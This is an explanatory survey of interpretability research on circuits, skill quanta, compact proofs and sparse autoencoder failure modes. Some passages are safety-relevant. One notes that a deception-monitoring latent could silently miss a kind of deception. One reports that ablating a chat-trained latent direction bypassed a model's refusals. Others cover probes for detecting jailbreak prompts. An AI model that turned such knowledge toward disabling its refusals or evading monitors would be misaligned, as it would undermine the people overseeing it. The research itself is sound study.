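Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked for signs of generalisation in one model at a time. Sun's premise was that a model with a general method should use the same circuit for every version of a task. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked every connection in Gemma 2 2B by how much it mattered, then compared the rankings across subtasks.

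The subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number formed one group, and problems with a longer second number formed another. The order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, but the model got 70% of problems right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the two-digit number came first. Accuracy fell from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits, and these two subtasks were also in different groups.

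Whether a model should use the same circuit for similar inputs depends on the task. In the language model phi-1.5, Sun found different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet adding them reduced the model's accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat the two versions differently. Adding parentheses to these expressions hardly changed the model's accuracy.

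The evidence is a correlation, and Sun accepts that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. Chance differences between samples can also change the circuit a search returns, as they did in the copying task with common and rare words. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such orderly groups of addition problems, but the groups could partly reflect how hard the problems are. By the time Sun compared the circuits, the accuracy scores already showed where the model failed. The method would be more valuable if it predicted failures on untested subtasks.

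Sun also reports that circuits became more stable when models reasoned step by step about sports questions. That result is weaker evidence about composition, because Sun divided the questions at random and so measured how much a circuit varied between samples.

### Does an explanation have to grow with the data?

These experiments leave open a more general argument for pessimism about rich data:

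1. Richer data contain more regularities.
2. A model trained on them learns those regularities.
3. A faithful explanation has to mention each one.
4. People can read only so much.

If all four are true, then beyond some level of richness, no explanation can be both faithful and readable.

More varied inputs do not always contain more regularities, as the ten-slot form shows. But natural text surely contains a great many. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way to think about how many. They conjecture that models learn separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that each one is either learned or not. Some are useful far more often than others. If $p_k$ is the share of predictions that use the $k$-th most common skill, they expect

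$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model that has learned the $n$ most common skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which matches the smooth improvement researchers see as models grow. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the conjecture is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta.

How much a readable list would cover depends heavily on $\alpha$. The rate at which the Pythia language models improve with size implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.083. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the 1,000 most common skills would account for about 46% of all uses, and the million most common for about 70%. The researchers also estimated the frequencies more directly by sorting a small model's predictions into clusters. That gave an $\alpha$ of about 0.24, which would raise the share of the 1,000 most common skills to about 83%. They put the uncertainty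 in this estimate at 0.2 or more, so it is also compatible with 0.083. With either value, a short list covers a lot of ordinary behaviour but leaves out a long tail of rarer skills, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare failures.

The conjecture is uncertain. It worked well on an artificial task with 500 separate subtasks, where networks learned each subtask suddenly and roughly in order of frequency. But in the Pythia models, performance on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. This could mean that most predictions use many quanta (discrete skills), or that quanta don't exist. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that everything is discrete is probably their riskiest. If most predictions use many quanta, a list of them is not enough, because the explanation must also include how they combine.

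### Skills made from other skills

The 2023 model treats skills as independent, but many skills seem to build on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied an artificial case in which a network received a string of 64 bits. Each basic task was to determine whether the number of 1s at four particular positions was odd or even. A composite task was to do the same for all 16 positions from four basic tasks.

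When the training data included the four basic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, but none of 40 learned it from data containing only the composite task, even after two billion examples. The likely reason is that the first layer learned to solve the basic tasks and the second layer combined the four answers. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task less often and much more slowly.

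In this case, the richer training data led the network to learn a method that can be explained more briefly than with a table of answers. A table for all combinations of 16 bits has 65,536 rows. Five tables of 16 rows each, four for the basic tasks and one for combining their answers, have 80 rows in total. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that they don't know how common such strong effects are in real data. There is some evidence from language models in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), which cites a study of training checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before composite ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the independent model with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. The domino model better predicts published rates of improvement, although the paper doesn't claim that the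 model fully describes them.

The explanation of a model can also get longer when the model fails to learn a regularity. If Gemma 2 2B had learned that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition, Sun's 64 addition subtasks would reduce to 36. It apparently had not, so an accurate explanation has to treat "six digits plus two" and "two digits plus six" as separate cases. One general rule often replaces many special ones, so the second premise can count against the conclusion.

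Reusing components also helps, because an explanation can describe a shared component once and refer back to it. With a loose enough standard of similarity, all 64 of Sun's subtasks belonged to a single group, which suggests that some components matter for addition in general. Reuse shortens the explanation less if a component does different things in different circuits, as one of GPT-2's name mover heads seems to do.

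Skills that are easy to list may also be hard to find in the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then removed as many neurons as possible while preserving performance on one task. Often a little training could still recover some performance on the other, so the two tasks had shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random seed. Extra training with a penalty on the number of neurons in use separated the two tasks. A description of a network's neurons can therefore be much longer than a description of its skills.

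### How much an explanation has to mention

The third premise depends on what counts as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) suggests scoring an explanation by adding the number of bits needed to state it to the number of bits of surprise that remain afterwards. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. For all 256 combinations, the output is TRUE. If each output could equally well have been FALSE, this is 256 bits of surprise. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same inputs and meet at a final OR gate. Three observations gradually explain the result:

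| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is usually TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns mean that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, and "this or its opposite" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates is almost worthless on its own, because it takes 15 bits to state and removes only slightly more, but it becomes valuable once someone notices the last pattern. Researchers who judge each finding by its immediate benefit could discard half of a good explanation.

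The example also shows that an explanation can grow much more slowly than the number of input combinations. A circuit built the same way with 16 inputs would have 65,536 combinations, but the same three patterns would take only 47 bits to state. Where no such pattern exists, the total stays high, and ARC accepts that a lookup table is then good enough. A model that has memorised thousands of unrelated facts, for example, needs a long explanation. The exact totals depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice about which alternatives to consider and how likely each one is. Counting one bit for the last gate assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal probability, and there is no agreed way to make this choice for a real network.

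Explanations can be long even when the task is trivial. In *AlgZoo*, ARC counts about 40 bits in its explanation of a 10-parameter network that only identifies the smaller of two numbers. More than half of those bits come from checking that certain quantities calculated from the weights are nearly equal. For deeper networks, the same kind of case-by-case explanation would take far more bits than the weights themselves. The data in these examples are as simple as they could be, and the length comes from how the network happens to do the task.

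### Proofs about a small network

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists. The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. So in a list of 63, 62 and two small numbers, 63 gets about 77% of the attention.

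Each proof is a calculation on the weights that gives a level below which the accuracy cannot fall. The researchers tried 102 strategies, and the main ones compare as follows:

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller account of how the head works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
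| The same, without a method for combining estimates more tightly | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the way the parts of a list combine. It checks only lists that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all the simple lists related to a mixed list, it is also right on the mixed list. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The case resembles the ten-slot form, but it involves a real network, where the interactions between parts are weak enough for the proof to handle.

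The guarantees fall in the lower rows, although the networks are the same, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. If ten errors of up to 1 could each be positive or negative, they would typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

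*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind as a general test, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues found that explanations closer to the real weights gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. But ARC, which supported the work, thinks that proofs will never be practical for large networks. It prefers estimates that treat the unexplained parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For the same network, its estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate can be badly wrong if the errors share a cause that nobody has noticed.

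Both approaches leave out most of what the network does, since they only aim to explain its accuracy. The argument from length is weakest here, because an account of one property can ignore any regularity that doesn't affect it, while a faithful account of everything a model does might have to mention every regularity. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues for a narrow target of this kind, estimating the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour from a model's internals. This may still be hard, since rare behaviour can depend on rare combinations of parts, and Hilton warns that such behaviour can become much more common when the inputs change.

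### Explanations that nobody reads in full

People can read only a limited amount, but that may be enough. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, people need to follow only the general argument, while a computer carries out the $2^{25}$ operations for a particular network. ARC hopes to automate more of the work. It plans to start with a general form of explanation that has many adjustable numbers, and to tune them during the model's training to minimize the total surprise. Its 2024 proposal describes this as a research direction and reports no results on a realistic network.

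Michaud and colleagues built an automatic method for finding a model's skills. It groups two predictions together if changing the model's weights would affect both in similar ways. They applied it to 10,000 confident and correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and obtained 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence, but others did not. The method required too much computation for larger models, and it assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which the researchers consider unrealistic. The clusters also identify skills without explaining how the model performs them.

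Automatic explanations still need checking, as the failed descriptions of signals in GPT-2's indirect-object circuits showed. A computer can read a million entries about how three slots interact, but testing 1,000 random forms would cover only about 12% of those entries.

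## Correlated, nested and rare features

In the ten-slot form, any filler could appear with any other, but the features of natural text depend on one another. A sentence about a spaniel, for example, is always also about a dog. These dependencies cause particular trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE reads a model's activations $a$ at one token, turns them into a long list of latent activations $f$, and rebuilds the original from that list:

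$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, determines when each latent is active. The decoder, on the right, gives each latent a direction to add to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, with strength $\lambda$, which pushes most latents to zero. Some versions count the active latents instead of adding up their activations, and a version called TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest.

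This formula has no term for meaning, and the hope that latents will match features comes instead from the superposition hypothesis, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates the hypothesis, which assumes that only a few features are active at once, that each is a single number times a fixed direction, and that these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. In the simplest toy models, the features are also independent of one another.

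SAEs work well when all of this holds. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues made artificial activations from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The features were active independently, one in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly.

### Nested features

The researchers then made the second feature appear only when the first was also active, in the way that "spaniel" implies "dog". They changed nothing else, so the second feature still appeared in 5% of examples. The SAE no longer found the two features. Its "dog" latent was active for every dog except spaniels, and its "spaniel" latent added both the "spaniel" and "dog" directions.

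The sparsity penalty explains why. Both dictionaries below reconstruct every example perfectly, but the second does it with less activity. The figures cover only these two latents and assume that each adds a direction of length 1:

| Dictionary | "Dog" latent active | "Spaniel" latent active | Active latents per example | Total activation per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 25% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
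| "Dog" hidden inside "spaniel" | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption" and proved that, in this setup, it lowers the training loss whenever one feature implies another. More training would therefore not remove it.

They found the same thing in SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with how many S-tokens it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", where a separate latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter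 far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed its "starts with S" component first, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Every SAE tested had some absorption, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active at once. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and a single other latent takes its place. It also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter elsewhere. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares directions instead of using ablation, so it can cover later layers.

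A gap in a spelling latent does little harm, but a gap in a latent used to monitor a model for deception could do more. If one kind of deception had its own latent, the general deception latent might not activate on that kind. The general latent's top-activating examples would still all look right, because they include only text on which it is active.

### Mixtures and combinations

Absorption can happen even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. Having too few latents causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls "hedging". Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and feature B accompanies feature A 20% of the time and never appears alone. If the latent's direction is purely A, the average squared error when A is active is 0.20. Adding a fifth of B to the direction reduces the error to 0.16, so the latent becomes a mixture of A and B. In the paper's experiments, hedging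 also occurred when B could appear without A but did so less often. A strong sparsity penalty prevented hedging if the correlation was weak enough, and an SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

These remedies may increase absorption, which became more common in Gemma with more latents and with greater sparsity. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but researchers generally assume it has far more than any SAE has latents, so some hedging is likely.

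SAEs can also learn combinations of features instead of the individual features, for the same reason that they tend to learn separate latents for a photo and its caption. With a "red triangle" latent, an SAE can activate one latent instead of two, "red" and "triangle". In earlier work that Chanin and colleagues describe, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

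Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that one dictionary could be right for a whole layer. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit looks up facts about elephants, and another uses size, for houses as well as animals. A dictionary of animals gives the elephant circuit one connection but the size circuit up to a thousand. A dictionary of attributes makes the size circuit simple but gives the elephant circuit 50 connections. Combining the two dictionaries does not help, because the animals and the attributes each add up to the full activation on their own. Each set would therefore have to count for half, and every circuit would seem to read from both.

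A critic replied that the attributes are the real units in this example, because the model could not tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts that the model could not represent an elephant without its attributes, but argues that it would still have circuits for particular animals, which a list of attributes would make very hard to recognise. His example is hypothetical, and he offers it as a guess about how real models work.

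### Features that are not single directions

Some features take more than one number to represent. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might count as two separate features by this test, but the days of the week apparently can't be split. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days lie in order around a circle. Experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months.

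An SAE tends to split the circle into separate latents. Latent activations cannot be negative, so covering the whole plane could take four latents, pointing left, right, up and down, with two active for most points. With seven latents, one per day, only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the seven latents, which look unrelated in a list. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed together, so the information was still there, spread across several latents.

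More recent evidence suggests that separate latents for the days may be less misleading than they seem. If the circle were a continuous scale, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues reported that the time of day shifts the representation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, while an equally large push out of the circle's plane changed it by one or two hours.

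Gupta and colleagues also found that in ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, and the arcs between them were empty. A latent for each day would describe these clusters quite well but omit the order of the days, which the model needs for arithmetic. A curve fitted through a few points can be as misleading as a list of separate latents.

An SAE's design also affects which features it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what several designs assume, including ReLU, the version in the formula above; JumpReLU, which adds a threshold; and SpaDE, which the paper introduces.

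| Type | A latent is active when the input is | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | among the best matches for that latent | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | close to the latent's reference point | Concepts lie some distance apart |

A flat boundary can't isolate a concept that lies between others. If three concepts are at −3, 1 and 3 on a line, any ReLU latent that is active at 1 is also active at −3 or 3. In a two-dimensional test, ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored an F1 of 1 on a concept at the edge but at most 0.5 on one near the middle, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

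TopK had trouble with concepts of different complexity. Hindupur and colleagues created five concepts, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for all of them and explained 80% of the variation in a concept only when $k$ was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. On activations from an image model, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten object classes more closely than those of the other designs. But SpaDE can split a concept into needlessly specific pieces, and all the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, unlike most features of text.

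### Context that builds up over a text

The training formula adds up a separate loss for each token, which treats the tokens as unrelated even though tokens in a text depend on one another. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that more features are active there, while standard SAEs assume that the typical number stays constant.

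The researchers proposed an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, that splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts one part from earlier tokens, and an SAE describes the part that is new. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with standard SAEs. To do so, they divided the model's activations into a component that changes slowly over the text and one that changes quickly, then scored how similar each description was to each component:

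| Description | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs therefore mostly captured what changes from word to word. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, their latents grouped the words according to the misleading first reading. The predictable part grouped them correctly and also divided stories into events, while SAE latents mostly grouped identical words.

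Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed the activations about as well as the best standard SAEs. However, its sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, and the predictable part makes up about three-quarters or more of the size of the reconstruction. Most of the activation is therefore represented in a way that shows the structure of a text, but not as a short list of latents.

A simpler option is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from trying this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred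 the averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged latents and 95% of the time with ordinary ones.

### Rare features and the choice of training data

A latent reduces the average reconstruction error roughly in proportion to how often its feature occurs. A latent for a feature found in one in a million tokens therefore reduces the error about a thousandth as much as a latent for an equally strong feature found in one in a thousand. When the number of latents is limited, training tends to leave out the rare feature, however important it is to the researcher.

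Refusal of harmful requests is a feature of this kind. General web text often mentions harmful things but seldom contains a harmful instruction to an assistant. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents. One used 400 million tokens of web text and the other used 400 million tokens of chat conversations. They also calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and tried to rebuild it from a few latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the web SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

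The usual quality scores barely reflected this. On chat data, the web SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. As with the sarcastic complaints in the shop's mail, a small group of inputs had little effect on the average.

Removing the chat latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. An SAE trained with chat data on the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained with web text on the chat model, so the training text mattered more than the model. Kissane and colleagues used one small model and one SAE per dataset, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other models.

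The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in those weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same. The random seed had a similarly strong effect on disentangled representations.

Bushnaq points out that a common measure also makes SAEs seem more complete than they are. Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and report how much of the loss they "recover". Suppose that a model's loss is 2, that it rises to 3 with the reconstruction, and that deleting the activations would raise it to 13. The SAE has recovered 10 of 11 points, or 91%, but a rise in loss from 2 to 3 makes a language model much worse. The best result Bushnaq knew of came from an SAE with 16 million latents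 for GPT-4. By his estimate, inserting it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

SAEs might still be useful even if they are incomplete. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. A simple probe uses all of a model's activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents would avoid those patterns and do better on new kinds of prompt.

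They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capitals. The simple probe was nearly perfect on these unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

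The researchers also trained simple probes on the SAE's reconstructions to find out whether the reconstructions had lost relevant information. The figures are the drop in AUROC compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After more training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on different ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the SAE kept nearly everything relevant.

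The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. Through one latent, they found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a pattern the simple probe might have relied on if they had not cleaned the data. One possible explanation for the result is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Alternatively, the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental patterns as clearly as the real ones.

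Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether latents could identify answerable questions, and found that they transferred inconsistently to new subjects. Anthropic researchers detecting misuse of biology found a slight advantage for SAEs when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from the same step. They concluded that SAEs were useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour but unlikely to transform the field, and they made SAE research a lower priority.

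### Repairs

Nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, address absorption directly. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. It adds up the losses:

$$\sum_{m}\left(\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Suppose that the smallest set contains the "dog" latent but not the "spaniel" latent. If "dog" is silent on spaniels, this set reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If "dog" is active, only the "spaniel" part is missing and the error is 1. Spaniels make up 5% of the examples, so absorption now costs an extra 0.05 per example, much more than it saves at the penalty strength Chanin and colleagues used.

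To test such repairs, researchers need data that are more realistic than a four-feature example but still have known answers. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most features belong to hierarchies, some are correlated, and a few are much more common than the rest. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent on how well it detected its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple probes trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974.

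Every feature in this benchmark is a single direction, so curved features cannot explain the shortfall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and their training are the bottleneck. They deliberately used fewer latents than features to match real models, which must also contribute. The score of 0.88 overstates the SAEs' performance because it averages over latents. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a different synthetic test.

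The benchmark also raises doubts about matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and had revealed shared concepts in CLIP. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better than any other design but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its match to the features got worse, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features.

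Of these repairs, nested dictionaries have some of the best support outside synthetic data. In SAEBench's tests on language models, they also gave the best latents, despite relatively poor reconstructions. Smith and colleagues credit them with substantial progress on absorption and on latents for combinations. But much of the evidence on absorption comes from spelling tasks. *Tree SAE* (2026), another design for nested features, also uses the first-letter task, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds families of related concepts. The general benchmarks need checking too, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the synthetic features to test whether a higher score means a better SAE.

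Training on data from the relevant domain also works on real models, as the refusal latent shows, but researchers have to know in advance which domain matters. Even then, this training only partly closed the gap in Google DeepMind's tests. SpaDE and Temporal Feature Analysis have given good results on activations from real models, but their designers built those tests around the weaknesses they wanted to fix.

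A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of the computation instead of a single state. The study that traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku used a version of this method. But transcoders still have a sparsity penalty and a single output direction per latent, so training still favors folding a general feature into a specific one. Smith and colleagues included transcoders among the methods they did not expect to transform interpretability soon.

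A more radical proposal is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. Goodfire argues that the weights are the model itself, while activations are only the inputs and outputs of its computation on a particular dataset. The method splits the weights into simple pieces that sum to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them to process any one input. This could handle Bushnaq's animal example, because the elephant circuit and the size circuit could each have pieces that read from their own directions, without a shared dictionary.

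The first version required too much computation and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced one that scales better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) used a third version to move from toy networks to a small language model, where Goodfire reports that it found small subnetworks responsible for specific, abstract behaviours. SAEs already run on far larger models. Anthropic, for example, used them to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 for its release report.

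## Whether richer data makes single neurons harder to read

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix too many features to be readable. If neurons mix features because rich data contain more features than a network has neurons, richer data should make neurons harder to read. Some evidence suggests that richer data make them easier to read, and in late 2026 researchers began to dispute whether most neurons mix features.

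### A video game with more levels

CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random from the same set of objects. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play the game from 64 × 64 pixel images. The network chose the character's moves and estimated the character's chance of reaching the coin.

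The researchers studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers. They used a standard method to combine the layer's channels into a few features, rather than looking at single neurons. Many of these features matched objects in the game, such as coins and buzzsaws. To check one of them, the researchers edited the network's weights to blind the network to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When buzzsaws were actually invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the feature did not capture.

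Hilton and colleagues then varied the number of levels in the training data. They trained two networks for each number, and two researchers rated how readable each network's eight features were. These are the averages:

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
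| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the difference did not show in training performance. With only 100 levels, a network can succeed by memorising them. One such network seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each level, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. With 100,000 levels, memorising works less well than recognising coins and buzzsaws, which people recognise too.

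Hilton and colleagues proposed an explanation they called the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop readable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects, but the objects always look much the same and the rules never change. Consistent with this, they found readable features for objects but not at lower or higher levels. The early layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colour, and the late layers responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

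Adding variety to the training data may have no effect if the task does not require it. When researchers tried to generate images that would strongly activate parts of a network trained to play a game, they got only clouds of colour. Retraining the network with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects did not help. The researchers suspect that the network could still play the game using simple visual shortcuts, so it did not need to learn more.

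The researchers considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They also disagreed a lot; for one network trained on 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. But both raters scored both of the 100,000-level networks much higher than the 100-level ones. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that too little variety can make features unreadable, although even 100,000 levels of CoinRun are far simpler than photographs or web text.

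### Cats, cars and InceptionV1

The best-known examples of neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share no relevant feature and the neuron happened to acquire both. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Examples like these helped persuade researchers of the superposition hypothesis.

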